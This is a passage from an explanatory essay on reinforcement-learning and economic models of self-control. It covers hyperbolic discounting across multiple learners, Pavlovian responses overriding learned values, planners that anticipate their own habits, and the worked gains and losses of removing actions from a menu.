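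An example with two learners shows how such an agent comes to commit itself. Suppose their discount factors are 0.1 and 0.9, and the agent chooses between 6 now and 10 two steps later. The impatient learner values these at 6 and 0.1, and the patient one at 6 and 8.1. The averages are 6 and 4.1, so the agent takes the 6. One step earlier, the averages are 3.0 for the smaller reward and 3.65 for the larger. The extra step cuts the impatient learner's values by 90% and the patient learner's by only 10%, which gives the patient learner more influence on the average. If the agent can remove the smaller reward at that point, it does, although each learner ranks the two rewards the same way at both times.

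The result depends on how the learners value the later choice. The patient learner would take the 10 if it were alone, but it has learned from experience that the agent takes the 6, so one step earlier it values reaching the choice at 5.4. Suppose each learner instead assumed that the agent would take the option that learner prefers, as the max in the habit's prediction error implies. The patient learner would then value reaching the choice at 7.29, and the average would be about 3.95. This is more than the 3.65 for committing, so the agent would keep its options open and then take the 6. The agent commits itself only if its values reflect what it actually does, and it can learn those values without a model of its own behavior.

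In Kurth-Nelson and Redish's *A reinforcement learning model of precommitment in decision making* (2010), an agent with 1,000 learners chose between a reward of 10 after one step and a reward of 50 after fifty steps. It chose the smaller reward 5.2 times as often as the larger. When it could remove the smaller reward 100 steps in advance, it did so 2.3 times as often as it left both available. The hyperbolic formula gives almost the same ratios, about 5.1 and 2.4, if the agent chooses options in proportion to their value. The formula also implies that the agent would favor commitment only if the opportunity came more than about ten steps before the choice.

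Pigeons show a similar pattern. In experiments from the early 1970s by Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green and by George Ainslie, some pigeons that preferred a smaller, sooner reward still disabled that option in advance when they could. They did so more often when the choice was further in the future.

Kurth-Nelson and Redish found that three other learning models with hyperbolic discounting could not commit themselves. Those models keep only one value for each state. If the free choice has a higher value than the restricted one before discounting, applying the same discount to both leaves the free choice higher. *Discounting of reward sequences* disputes this for one of the three. In unpublished simulations, that model did commit itself after a small change made its discounting depend on the reward still available in a trial instead of the trial's total reward.

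The tendency to commit is also sensitive to the set of learners. In one test, it disappeared with 100 learners instead of 1,000, although the two discount curves were almost the same. Raising the highest discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 brought it back. Over long delays, a single very patient learner can contribute most of the average value.

In their later review, *Don't Let Me Do That!*, Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012) consider how a change of preference could arise between systems as well as within one. One possibility is that the habit discounts faster than the planner and takes control when the choice arrives, while the planner controls the earlier decision about whether to face it. The planner might then remove the tempting action because it foresees what the habit will do. They cite brain imaging by Tanaka and colleagues (2004) in which activity in different parts of the striatum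 matched different discount rates. This is evidence for several discount rates, but it does not show that the habit discounts faster than the planner.

### Impatience and cues in unhealthy behavior

If lapses from good intentions came mainly from steep discounting, people's discount rates should predict them. Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2014) reviewed 112 studies in *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* and found mixed support for this prediction. People who discount money steeply are more likely to smoke, for instance. A meta-analysis by MacKillop and colleagues put the difference in discounting between smokers and non-smokers at 0.57 standard deviations.

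Discounting of future health predicted behavior poorly in the four studies that measured it, although it should matter more than discounting of money. In one, by Chapman and Coups, 85% of the participants did not significantly discount a future flu-like illness, and how much participants discounted illness was unrelated to whether they accepted a free flu vaccine. Their discounting of money did predict whether they accepted it. Of those who did not discount money, 45% accepted the vaccine, compared with 29% of those who did.

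Story and colleagues also conclude that environmental cues or changes in a person's condition often trigger unintended unhealthy acts. Hyperbolic discounting has no term for cues, since it depends only on the size and delay of rewards. The researchers therefore propose that discounting later harm helps to start a behavior, which repetition then turns into a habit. Cues can still trigger the habit after the person's goals change. On this account, a smoker's high discount rate might help to explain her first cigarettes better than her later ones. Correlations between discounting and smoking cannot test this sequence, because they do not show which system led someone to smoke a given cigarette.

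### Innate responses that defeat learned ones

Signals of reward can trigger innate actions, which are called Pavlovian responses. For example, a pigeon will start to peck a key if the key lights up whenever food arrives, even though the food comes whether or not the pigeon pecks. In 1969, Williams and Williams withheld the food on any trial in which the pigeon pecked the lit key. The pigeons pecked less but did not stop, and so lost food.

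Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006), in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, model this as a contest between the innate response and learned values. The pigeon learns correctly that withholding a peck brings a reward of 1 and pecking brings 0. It also learns v, the average reward per trial, which measures how strongly the lit key predicts food. The learned advantage of withholding has the weight 1 − ω and the innate urge to peck, which is proportional to v, has the weight ω. The tendency to withhold exceeds the tendency to peck by

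(1 − ω) − ωv

and the larger this number is, the more often the pigeon withholds. With ω = 0.2, the model settles at withholding on about 95% of trials. With ω = 0.8 it settles at about 38%, so the pigeon misses the food on most trials. The urge partly limits itself, since a pigeon that loses food by pecking comes to expect less food and feels less urge to peck.

The peck does not fit the earlier division between slips and temptations. It is not a slip, because the cached value of pecking is correctly 0, so the peck does not come from outdated information and more training will not remove it. Pecking also brings no reward sooner, so it is not a temptation. The pigeon might still peck even if a planner with perfect information and an accurate habit both favored withholding. Covering the key would prevent the loss.

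Animals show similar failures. Keller and Marian Breland described animals that learned to drop an object into a chute for food, then later became unable to let go of it. Wolfgang Köhler placed food behind a curved fence. Dogs ran around the fence when he released them far from the food, but ran straight at the food and failed to reach it when he released them close to it.

Dayan and colleagues simulated this kind of attraction in a maze containing food and a light that had previously signaled food. When ω was small, the agent went to the food. At intermediate values, the light diverted the agent only when it started at certain points, and at high values the light drew it in from almost anywhere.

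Dayan and colleagues attribute much apparent impatience to a tendency to approach rewards within reach. Someone walking to work may turn into a bakery because the buns attract her, even if she doesn't discount the future steeply. They contrast this explanation with theories in which an emotional system pursues only short-term goals. They concede that it is incomplete, because people also discount hyperbolically in purely verbal tasks that offer nothing to approach.

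They also expect innate responses to disrupt habits more than plans. A planner that searches through consequences would represent the lost food explicitly, which might make the error easier to prevent. In a habitual controller, an innate urge and a learned preference would compete on equal terms. This could explain why some of the Brelands' animals performed well at first and got worse with practice. Lesions that shift control between the planner and the habitual controller could test the idea.

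Dayan and colleagues say that the innate system does not need different aims. In their model, it values the same outcomes as the learned controllers but has only a few rigid actions for pursuing them, mainly approach and withdrawal. In the equations, however, the urge to peck has the same effect as a bonus for pecking. An observer who assumed the pigeon was a single rational agent would conclude that it enjoys pecking, much as Peysakhovich's observer inferred a liking for donuts. Behavior in this one task is not enough to tell whether the innate system has a different goal or pursues the same goal poorly.

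### Why build an agent with conflicting parts?

A pigeon's innate tendency to peck may be worth having even if it occasionally loses the bird food, because learning which actions work takes time and mistakes. Dayan and Seymour, in *Values and actions in aversion*, describe innate responses as evolution's inflexible alternative to that learning. Approaching a sign of food usually helps, and pigeons even learn key pecking faster when the food comes regardless than when only pecks earn it. Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw, in *Deciding How To Decide*, see a common structure in many problems of self-control, where an easy default competes with a more demanding way of deciding.

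This explains why an agent might have a crude part, but not why its parts should have different aims. In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, Livnat and Pippenger (2006) analyze decision-making structures mathematically and find that, under realistic physiological limits, the best structure can contain agents in conflict even though the whole has a single purpose. They conclude that such conflict, though it looks wasteful, can arise inside a collective even if natural selection acts only on the collective.

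Suppose an animal survives only if neither its food nor its water runs out, and no part of its brain can read both levels. One part reads the food level and pushes for eating, the other reads the water level and pushes for drinking, and the animal follows the stronger push. Each push equals the amount missing from that store. If both stores hold 10 when full and now hold 3 of food and 7 of water, the push for eating is 10 − 3 = 7, the push for drinking is 10 − 7 = 3, and the animal eats. It always attends to the more urgent need, as a central planner with both readings would, even though the two parts disagree at almost every choice.

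*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023) tests a similar design in simulated learners. One kind of agent learned a single value that combined all its needs. The other consisted of modules that each learned about one need and competed for control. In a changing world, the modular agents were much better at keeping their internal variables in balance.

One likely advantage of separate values is that they preserve how much each reward contributes, which a single cached value loses. Suppose a pond offers food worth 6 and water worth 4. A single learner stores 10, and if the agent has just drunk its fill, that value stays at 10 until the agent returns to the pond and updates it. A modular agent can turn down its water module at once and value the pond at 6. It would still overvalue the pond if the food there spoiled, because the food module also caches a total.

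These modules differ in their rewards, so their success gives a designer no reason to make a habit less patient than the planner. The difference in rewards also complicates the case for commitment. Peysakhovich can say which system should prevail because he takes system 2's reward to be the person's true utility. Neither the food module's reward nor the water module's is the animal's true utility. If the food module could block the way to water whenever it had control, it would gain control more often later, and the animal could die of thirst.

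## Planners that anticipate their own habits

A habit can favor the wrong action because its cached values are out of date or because it pursues different rewards. In both cases the planner can often predict the mistake, but the planning formula used so far doesn't account for it. The value it gives a later state is based on the best action available there, which assumes the planner will make every later choice. An agent whose habit sometimes takes control can do better by planning for the habit's choices too.

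### Two rooms

*Model based planners reflect on their model-free propensities* (Moran, Keramati and Dolan, 2021) illustrates this with an agent that chooses which of two rooms to act in next. Each room offers a left and a right action. In room 1 the right action is worth 1 and the left −1, and in room 2 the values are reversed. The agent's habit currently favors left in both rooms.

A Bellman planner assumes that it will make all later choices itself, so it expects to get 1 in either room and is indifferent between them. A self-reflective planner accounts for the habit's influence on its later choices. Suppose the lapse probability p is 0.3. Room 2 is still worth 1, because the planner and the habit would take the same action there. Room 1 is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4, so the self-reflective planner enters room 2.

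In general, a self-reflective planner values a state s at

V(s) = (1 − p) × max Q(s, a) + p × Q(s, h)

where h is the action the habit would take in s. It then uses V(s′) wherever the Bellman planner would use the value of the best next action. With p = 0 the two planners are identical. Inside either room, both would try to take the action worth 1. They differ only in how they value the rooms beforehand.

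In Bernheim and Rangel's theory of addiction, a person in the cold mode is a self-reflective planner because she considers how using the drug now would affect her behavior in the hot mode. The difference here is in what the planner expects, whereas Peysakhovich's naive and sophisticated versions differ in what the impulsive system expects.

### Walking beside a cliff

Machine learning has a well-known counterpart in which the lapses are random actions. A learner has to try actions it does not currently value most, or it might never discover that one of them is better. A common method is to take a random action with a small probability ε and the highest-valued action otherwise.

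In *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto compare two such learners, Q-learning and Sarsa, on a grid with a cliff between the start and the goal. Each step has a reward of −1, but stepping off the cliff has a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The shortest route runs along the cliff's edge. With ε = 0.1, Q-learning comes to favor this route and occasionally falls, while Sarsa learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid and collects more reward per attempt.

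The two learners differ in one term of the prediction error. Q-learning uses the error given earlier for the habit, which includes the value of the best next action. Sarsa uses

δ = r + γQ̂(s′, a′) − Q̂(s, a)

where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next. If that action is a random step off the cliff, Sarsa lowers the value of the step that brought the agent to the edge. Q-learning lowers only the value of stepping off, which the agent would never do except at random.

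A random step is equally likely to go in any of four directions, so each step along the edge has a 2.5% chance of ending in a fall. Over ten steps the chance is about 22%, so the expected loss is more than 20. A route one row further from the edge is only two steps longer.

*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) shows the same contrast with ε = 0.3 and explains that the edge is the best route if all later actions will also be the best ones, as the Bellman planner assumes. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Q-learning evaluates the greedy policy, which always takes the highest-valued action, while Sarsa evaluates the policy the agent actually follows. If the rate of random steps gradually falls to zero, both learners end up on the edge.

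Neither learner plans, so an agent can adapt to its own lapses without a model of them. But Sarsa has to experience some falls first. A self-reflective planner that knew the grid and its own lapse probability could choose the safer route on its first attempt and return to the edge as soon as it learned that its lapses had stopped.

Random steps also differ from a habit, which favors particular actions. In *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2018) look for the best plan for an agent that follows some other fixed rule with probability p. The rule can be anything, so this covers both random steps and habits. They prove that this is an ordinary planning problem in a modified world, where choosing an action produces its usual results with probability 1 − p and the results of the other rule's action with probability p. The planner can therefore treat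 its lapses as randomness in the world and use its usual methods.

### What the planner has to know

A self-reflective planner needs to know which action the habit would take in each later state and the probability p that the habit would control the choice there. Both can vary between states. For example, people relied almost entirely on habit in the two-step task while also doing a second task, so a planner that expects to be distracted should assume a higher p.

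If the agent acts on a weighted average of the two controllers' values, as in the 2011 model by Daw and colleagues, the values in each room determine whether the habit prevails, rather than chance. Suppose the weight on planning is 0.39 and the habit's cached values in room 1 are 2 for left and 0 for right. The averages are then about 0.83 for left and 0.39 for right, so without any randomness the agent goes left every time. The planner should therefore treat p as 1 in this room, and as 0 in a room where the average favors the better action.

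The planner might get this information directly from the cached values. *Model based planners reflect on their model-free propensities* cites evidence that people already use these values to shorten their planning. *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal-directed spectrum* proposes such a method, plan-until-habit, in which the agent searches a few steps ahead and then uses cached values for the steps beyond.

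A plan-until-habit agent that stopped searching at the door of room 1 would value the room at 2, the cached value of going left, and so favor entering it. A self-reflective planner would infer from that high cached value that its habit will go left and lose 1, which is a reason to avoid the room. Moran and colleagues suggest that an agent could combine the two methods by anticipating its habits within a limited search.

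*Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* (Piray and Daw, 2021) describes a related model that makes planning easier by having the agent optimize around a default way of acting. This biases its plans slightly towards the default. The agent uses the default to simplify the calculation, whereas a self-reflective planner considers its habit because it expects to lapse into it.

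An agent without access to its cached values could still learn about its habits by observing its own behavior. Moran and colleagues mention a theory in social psychology that people learn about themselves much as they learn about others. They also cite a study in which observers took a person's habits into account when predicting that person's actions.

Observation alone may not be enough, because a habit changes as the agent acts. If the agent went left in room 1 several times, the bad outcomes would lower the cached value of going left until the habit switched to going right. The proof by Shani and colleagues assumes a fixed rule, so a planner that applied it to a habit that is still changing would predict too many later lapses in that room.

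### When the planner is wrong about its lapses

In the choice between the two rooms, any value of p above zero leads to the right decision. The exact value matters when the room with the troublesome habit could also give a higher reward. Suppose a third room gives a reward of 0.6 whatever the agent does there. Room 1 is worth 1 − 2p, so it is the better choice if p is below 0.2.

If p is really 0.1 and the planner assumes 0.3, it values room 1 at 0.4 and enters the third room instead. It gets the 0.6 it expected, but room 1 would have given it 0.8 on average. If p is really 0.3 and the planner assumes 0.1, it expects 0.8 from room 1 but gets only 0.4 on average, less than the 0.6 it could have had in the third room. A Bellman planner makes the most extreme version of this second mistake because it assumes that p is zero.

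Shani and colleagues prove that whenever an agent follows the best plan for some lapse probability and then lapses less often than that, it does at least as well as it expected. An agent that overestimates its lapses may still be too cautious, because another plan might have been better. The result gives no guarantee for an agent that underestimates its lapses.

In this example, each error reduces the average reward by 0.2, but underestimating p is usually worse when a lapse has a very bad outcome. If the wrong action in room 1 were worth −100, as at the cliff, a planner that assumed p = 0 when p was actually 0.3 would get 0.7 − 30 = −29.3 on average. A planner that stayed away from the room because it overestimated p would lose at most 0.4, the difference between 1 and the 0.6 of the third room.

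However, overestimation can last longer. A planner can correct its estimate by entering room 1 and finding out how often it lapses there, but it gets no such evidence if it always avoids the room. Similarly, a habit learns nothing about an action that the planner never lets the agent take.

Shani and colleagues also consider how much lapses can cost in total. If a single lapse never loses more than L, a planner that allows for its lapses correctly loses at most

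pL / (1 − γ)

compared with an agent that never lapses. In room 1, L is 2, so with p = 0.3 the expected loss is 0.6 per visit. An agent with γ = 0.9 that had to choose in such a room at every step would lose 6 in total.

In one of their mazes, an agent that allows for its lapses gives up the goal. A narrow passage beside a cliff separates the start from a goal with a reward of 1, and a few squares on the near side give a tiny reward. When the agent takes a random step 30% of the time, its best plan is to stay on the near side. When the researchers reduced the rate to 10% in and around the passage but left it at 30% elsewhere, learners that allowed for their random steps performed better. An agent may gain more from making lapses rare at a dangerous point than from avoiding that point.

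They also tested the idea on five Atari games in which one wrong move can end an attempt. Their agents made random moves 1% of the time in training and 0.1% of the time in testing. In Riverraid, the better of two versions that allowed for random moves scored 12,846 in testing, against 9,049 for the standard algorithm. But in Breakout it scored 392, against the standard algorithm's 402.

### Do people plan for their habits?

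To find out whether people are self-reflective planners, Moran and colleagues recruited 41 students in London and analyzed data from 30. They excluded four who repeated the same answers throughout to make the task easier to remember, and seven who did not perform significantly above chance. They chose these rules and the sample size before collecting data.

Participants first memorized the favorite animal and vegetable of four people shown in pictures. Each person had a different favorite vegetable, but two people shared each favorite animal. For example, a man in sunglasses and a child both favored the sheep. On each of 300 choice trials, participants had two seconds to pick one of two people. They received that person's animal, which might bring 3 points, and then the person's vegetable, which might bring 1 point. The chances of winning these points drifted between 25% and 75%.

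After every ten trials, participants answered two questions, 60 in all, that let them change some of the rewards. Each question showed two vegetables whose owners shared an animal, such as the man's garlic and the child's potato. Participants had to choose which vegetable would have a 75% chance of giving a point and which would have a 25% chance, with no time limit. The chances then started to drift again.

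A Bellman planner has no reason to prefer either setting in this task. Suppose the sheep is worth 1.5 points on average. Giving garlic the higher chance makes the man worth 2.25 and the child 1.75, and giving it to potato reverses these values. Since the two people appear equally often, a planner that always picks the better option has the same expected total either way.

A self-reflective planner gives the higher chance to the vegetable of the person the habit favors. Suppose a trial offers the man, whose vegetable is garlic, and the child, whose vegetable is potato. The habit favors the man and makes the choice with probability p = 0.3. If garlic has the 75% chance, both controllers pick the man and the vegetable is worth 0.75 points on average. If potato has it, the planner picks the child but the habit picks the man, and the average falls to 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.6.

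The choice trials showed that participants used both controllers. After winning points from the sheep by picking the man, participants were more likely to pick him again over the child, although the child would have brought the same sheep. This suggests habit, which credits only the person chosen. When the man was not available, winning points from his sheep made participants more likely to pick the child, which requires a model of who favors what.

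The main test measured how points won from animals affected the next setting. Suppose a participant has given garlic the higher chance. Points won from the sheep by picking the man strengthen the habit of picking him, so a self-reflective planner should become more likely to repeat the setting. Points won from the sheep by picking the child should make a repeat less likely, and points won through the other two people should not matter.

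| Person through whom participants won points from an animal | Effect on the log-odds of repeating the setting |
|---|---|
| Owner of the vegetable set to 75% | 0.23 |
| Owner of the vegetable set to 25% | −0.08 |
| One of the other two people | 0.11 |

An effect of 0.23 means that each win multiplied the odds of repeating the setting by about 1.26. The effect of −0.08 did not differ significantly from zero. The positive effect for the unrelated people suggests that participants also formed a habit of repeating settings that had preceded good results. But such a habit would raise all three effects equally, so the differences between them are the evidence for self-reflective planning.

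Overall, differences this large would arise by chance about four times in 1,000. All three pairwise differences were also significant, but Moran and colleagues used one-sided tests. In a two-sided test, the probability of the difference between 0.23 and 0.11 arising by chance would rise from 3.1% to about 6%, above the usual 5% threshold.

### Rival explanations and limits

Moran and colleagues built a computational model that included other reasons for choosing a setting. One was mental laziness, since a participant could avoid learning new values by giving the higher chance to the vegetable that already seemed more valuable. The main test used points from animals because these do not affect the values of vegetables. The model also included tendencies to repeat successful settings, try new ones, and pick people not chosen recently, as well as fixed preferences for some of the people.

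They then removed self-reflective planning from the model and simulated data from the reduced version. The full model fit the real data better than the reduced model did, by a margin that would arise in fewer than one in 1,000 simulated experiments. The reduced model also failed to reproduce the differences between the three effects. The rival influences were real too, since removing any of them made the fit significantly worse.

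This result depends partly on how the models are compared. The Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes a model for extra parameters, usually favored the simpler models even when the researchers had simulated the data from the full model. Their own method detected each influence on the settings in at least 92% of such tests.

Participants whose choices were more habitual also planned more for their habits (correlation 0.56), which makes sense because they had more to gain from doing so. Those who planned more for their habits also took longer over the settings (correlation 0.50). Planning for habits also correlated with the strength of planning in the choice trials (0.40), but this correlation was no longer significant after the researchers allowed for errors in estimating the two quantities together.

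However, the model does not directly represent participants' expectations about lapses. It measures self-reflective planning by how strongly a person's cached value influences participants to give that person's vegetable the higher chance. A participant who had come to like the man might favor garlic simply because it was his, without considering any later choice. The longer response times are evidence against such a quick association but do not rule it out.

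People might also match rewards to habits to save effort. Moran and colleagues suggest that a conflict between plan and habit could signal a need for effortful mental control. In room 1, suppose a planner never lapses, but overriding the habit carries an effort penalty of κ = 0.3 times the difference between the habit's cached values for the two actions. If that difference is 2, the penalty is 0.6, and the room is again worth 0.4. We cannot tell from the experiment whether participants were avoiding lapses or effort.

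The researchers acknowledge that they ran only one experiment, with a fairly small sample and a complicated new task. They call for replications, but none appears to have followed. Participants' habits were also recent, since rewards kept changing and there was little time to form the automatic responses that overtraining produces in rats.

Participants in this task could not remove an action. They could make the habit's preferred choice more rewarding, but all four people remained available on later trials. Moran and colleagues expect that helping people anticipate their habits would also make them better at binding themselves, for example by setting deadlines to avoid procrastinating, but they did not test this.

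## When a planner gains by removing actions from the habit

A planner that can remove actions from a later menu has a stronger remedy than Moran and colleagues' participants, who changed the rewards. The habit cannot choose a removed action, but it will choose another one instead, so the remedy can still fail.

### Removing an action and ignoring it

Leaving an action out of a plan does not stop the habit from taking it. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) studied how people leave things out when they plan. Their task, described in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, has six states with two actions in each. Participants first learned where every action led, then planned between two and eight moves ahead, with 256 possible sequences at eight moves. Huys and colleagues found that people stopped evaluating a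 sequence as soon as they came to a large loss, even when doing so was clearly against their interest. This pruning shortens the planner's search through the decision tree.

A planner that prunes a lever press leaves it out of its search, but the lever is still available and the habit may still press it. Commitment makes the action unavailable to both controllers. In software, a programmer can do this by masking the action so that no controller can select it.

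### The gain from a smaller menu

Suppose that the habit determines the action with probability p, whatever the menu, and that the planner's model is correct. A menu is then worth

(1 − p) × value of the best action + p × value of the habit's choice

where both values are true ones, not cached ones. This is the self-reflective planner's formula from the previous section. Subtracting the value of the full menu from that of a smaller one, and then the price of the restriction, gives

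gain = p × (improvement in the habit's choice) − (1 − p) × (loss in the planner's best option) − price

The planner should restrict the menu if this gain is positive. In the original lever example, lever A has a cached value of 10 and a true value of 2, and waiting has a cached and a true value of 6. Removing lever A raises the true value of the habit's choice from 2 to 6. The planner loses nothing, because it would have waited anyway. With p = 0.3, the gain is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so the planner should give up as much as 1.2 in reward to impose the restriction.

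If p is 0 and the planner can act as it likes without penalty, the gain is never positive. The first term is zero, and the best action on a smaller menu can't be better than the best on the full one. *Temptation* (Lipman and Pesendorfer, 2011), a survey of economic theories of commitment, describes this as the standard case.

The formula also narrows down which actions are worth removing. The habit chooses the action with the highest cached value, so removing any other action leaves its choice unchanged. To make the habit choose a particular action, the planner has to remove every action with a higher cached value. It can therefore rank the actions by cached value and consider removing the first, the first two, and so on, stopping when its own best action has the highest cached value of those left. With ten actions, the planner has to compare at most ten menus of remaining actions, out of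 1,023 possible menus.

### Two levers and three mechanisms

Removing the action with the highest cached value from the habit can do harm if the action with the next-highest cached value is actually worse. Suppose the box has a second lever, B, with a cached value of 8 and a true value of −5.

| Action | Cached value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Press lever A | 10 | 2 |
| Press lever B | 8 | −5 |
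| Wait | 6 | 6 |

The effect of removing a lever depends on how the habit influences the agent. Under random lapses, the habit determines the action with probability 0.3. Under a control cost, the planner always decides, but it loses κ = 0.25 for each unit of cached value that the habit forgoes. Under a deliberation cost, the planner can take control whenever there is a choice to make, but it loses a fixed amount of 1 if it does. The next table gives the value of each menu.

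| Menu | Random lapses | Control cost | Deliberation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both levers and waiting | 4.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Without lever A | 2.7 | 5.5 | 5 |
| Without lever B | 4.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Waiting only | 6 | 6 | 6 |

When lapses are random, removing lever A does harm because the habit then picks lever B, which is even worse. On the full menu, a lapse leads to lever A, and the menu is worth 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8. Without lever A, a lapse leads to lever B, and the value falls to 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × (−5) = 2.7.

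With a control cost, removing the same lever, A, helps because it lowers the highest cached value the agent has to resist. On the full menu that value is 10, so the control cost of waiting is 0.25 × (10 − 6) = 1. Without lever A the value is 8, and the cost falls to 0.5. The agent waits on either menu, so the true value of lever B, which gives bad food, has no effect.

With a deliberation cost, removing lever A changes nothing. The planner loses 1 when it waits instead of following the habit, however strongly the habit favors a lever. It avoids this loss only when a single action is left, because there is then nothing to decide.

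These results hold only if the costs are low enough for the agent to wait. If κ were above 2, the agent with a control cost would press lever A on the full menu and get 2. Without lever A, waiting would be worth less than 2 after the control cost, so removing the lever would hurt this agent too. The same happens if the deliberation cost is above 4.

For an agent that acts on a weighted average of true and cached values, removing lever A alone is enough. With a planning weight of 0.39, the median from the two-step task, the averages are 6.88 for lever A, 6 for waiting and 2.93 for lever B. The agent therefore presses lever A on the full menu and gets 2. Without lever A, it waits and gets 6, a gain of 4. It doesn't press lever B because the average partly reflects how bad that lever is, whereas a habit that takes over completely does not take this into account.

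Under random lapses, a planner that considers removals one at a time would also miss the best restriction. Removing lever A alone loses 2.1 and removing lever B alone gains nothing, but removing both gains 1.2. A planner that prunes could make the opposite mistake and choose a harmful restriction. If it had left lever B out of its calculations because of the large loss, it would expect 6 after removing lever A but get 2.7 on average.

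### Why random lapses violate set-betweenness

Set-betweenness requires a combined menu to be worth no less than the worse of its two parts and no more than the better. Random lapses break this rule in the two-lever example. Lever A alone is worth 2, and a menu of lever B and waiting is worth 2.7, but a menu of all three actions is worth 4.8.

The combination is better because the second menu gives the planner a good action, waiting, and the first gives the habit a less harmful one, lever A. With a control cost, the agent makes only one choice, so it can't benefit from both menus in this way. The combination is then worth 5, which is between the values of lever A alone (2) and the second menu (5.5).

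The violation occurs for every p strictly between 0 and 1, because the combined menu is then worth 6 − 4p, which is more than either of its parts (2 and 6 − 11p). At p = 0 or p = 1, the combined menu is worth the same as the better part, and the axiom holds. This fits a theorem Lipman and Pesendorfer report, which states that two kinds of agent satisfy set-betweenness. One has a linear control cost. The other, from a 1955 model by the economist Robert Strotz, always gives in to temptation and knows it, like an agent with p = 1.

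The dieter who did not know whether she would crave chocolate or chips broke the axiom in the other direction, because the combined menu was worse than its parts. *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2009) adds a case much closer to the two levers. A dieter can have broccoli or high-fat ice cream. Adding low-fat frozen yogurt may improve the menu, because on a bad day she can satisfy her craving for chocolate with less harm. In the paper's model, she follows her diet without difficulty half the time and is tempted the other half. Without that uncertainty, if she would choose broccoli over yogurt, she would never eat the yogurt, and adding it could only make self-control harder. Her two rankings conflict with set-betweenness only if the independence axiom is also assumed, whereas the lever values conflict with set-betweenness directly.

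Dekel and colleagues propose weaker axioms that allow such cases. One requires that, for every menu, the agent would be at least as happy committing to some item on it as keeping the whole menu. Random lapses satisfy this axiom, since an agent that can only wait gets 6 and no menu here is worth more. If commitment carries no penalty and nothing is uncertain, leaving only the best action is therefore always safe, but removing only some of the bad actions can make the agent worse off.

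Real commitments are often partial in this way. Dekel and colleagues point out that people can rarely bind themselves to one exact course of action. Someone who commits to a minimum level of saving protects herself against overspending. But if she is also tempted to put off home repairs, the commitment may make that problem worse.

### What the choice of menus reveals

An observer often can't tell from an agent's restrictions whether it fears lapses or wants to avoid effort. For any agent with a linear control cost, *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence* (Dekel and Lipman, 2012) constructs another agent that has no control cost, gives in at random and values every menu in exactly the same way.

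The construction works as follows for the agent with κ = 0.25. Its counterpart has a later self that ranks actions by

0.25 × cached value + t × true value

where t is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A low t means a strong temptation. On the full menu, waiting scores 1.5 + 6t, lever A scores 2.5 + 2t and lever B scores 2 − 5t. The later self presses lever A when t is below 0.25 and otherwise waits, so the menu is worth 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5. Without lever A, it presses lever B only when t is below 1/22, or about 4.5% of the time, and the menu is worth 5.5. These are the values in the control-cost column.

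Randomness alone does not make removing lever A harmful. This later self presses lever B much less often than it would have pressed lever A, because its choices take lever B's low true value into account. In the earlier case of random lapses, removing lever A is harmful because the habit takes control 30% of the time, however bad its favorite action is. It is reasonable to assume that a habit ignores consequences in this way if it has not tried lever B since it went bad.

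Economists have also studied a fixed lapse probability. In *A "Dual Self" Representation for Stochastic Temptation* (Chatterjee and Krishna, 2009), an "alter ego" makes the second-period choice with a constant probability. Dekel and Lipman note that this model is a special case of their random one. Unlike their construction with a variable t, it does not nest the linear control cost.

Fixed lapses also make a menu's value jump. Suppose the menu is lever B and waiting, and the cached value of waiting rises slowly from 6. The menu's value stays at 2.7 until the cached value of waiting passes 8, the cached value of lever B. The habit then switches to waiting, and the menu's value jumps to 6. With a control cost, it would rise smoothly from 5.5 to 6. Dekel and Lipman consider such jumps implausible and show that they disappear if the strength of temptation varies smoothly enough. A habit that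 chooses partly at random, as in most published models, would also avoid them.

An observer can tell the two agents apart only by seeing what each chooses from its menu. On the full menu, the agent with the control cost always waits, while the other presses lever A a quarter of the time. If instead the two agents behaved alike on every menu and ranked single actions alike, the one with the control cost would have a stronger preference for commitment. In the simplest case, both always wait, but only the agent with the control cost has to resist the levers. It would give up as much as 1 unit of reward to remove them, while the other agent has no reason to remove them.

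### When the removed action might become useful

So far the planner has known that lever A would stay bad. Suppose instead that its food regains its old value of 10 with probability q before the next choice, and that the planner will learn whether it has. The menu again contains only lever A and waiting, with p = 0.3.

If the agent keeps the lever and the food recovers, planner and habit both press and get 10. If the food stays bad, the menu is worth 4.8 as before. Without the lever, the agent always gets 6. Removing it therefore pays only if

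6 > 10q + 4.8 × (1 − q)

which means that q has to be below 1.2/5.2, or about 0.23. At q = 0.1, keeping the lever is worth 5.32 and the planner should remove it. At q = 0.5, keeping it is worth 7.4 and the planner should leave it in place, despite the lapses.

In this example, a lapse on a bad day loses 4, as does having no lever on a good day, so the limit on q is p/(1 + p). With p = 0.1, the limit is about 0.09. With p = 1, it is 0.5, so even an agent that always acts from habit should keep the lever if the food is more likely than not to recover.

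The limits are similar if the habit's influence is modeled as a cost. With the control cost from the table, the agent resists on bad days for a net value of 5 and presses on good days without incurring that cost, so removal is better if q is below 0.2. If the agent must also incur the deliberation cost of 1 to find out whether the food is good, the limit rises to 0.25.

The planner would do better still if it could restrict the habit after learning about the food but before the habit acts. It would then get 10 on good days and 6 on bad ones. At q = 0.5 that averages 8, compared with 7.4 for keeping the lever and 6 for removing it in advance. Restricting the habit in advance is useful only if the habit would otherwise act first, or if the planner could not do so later.

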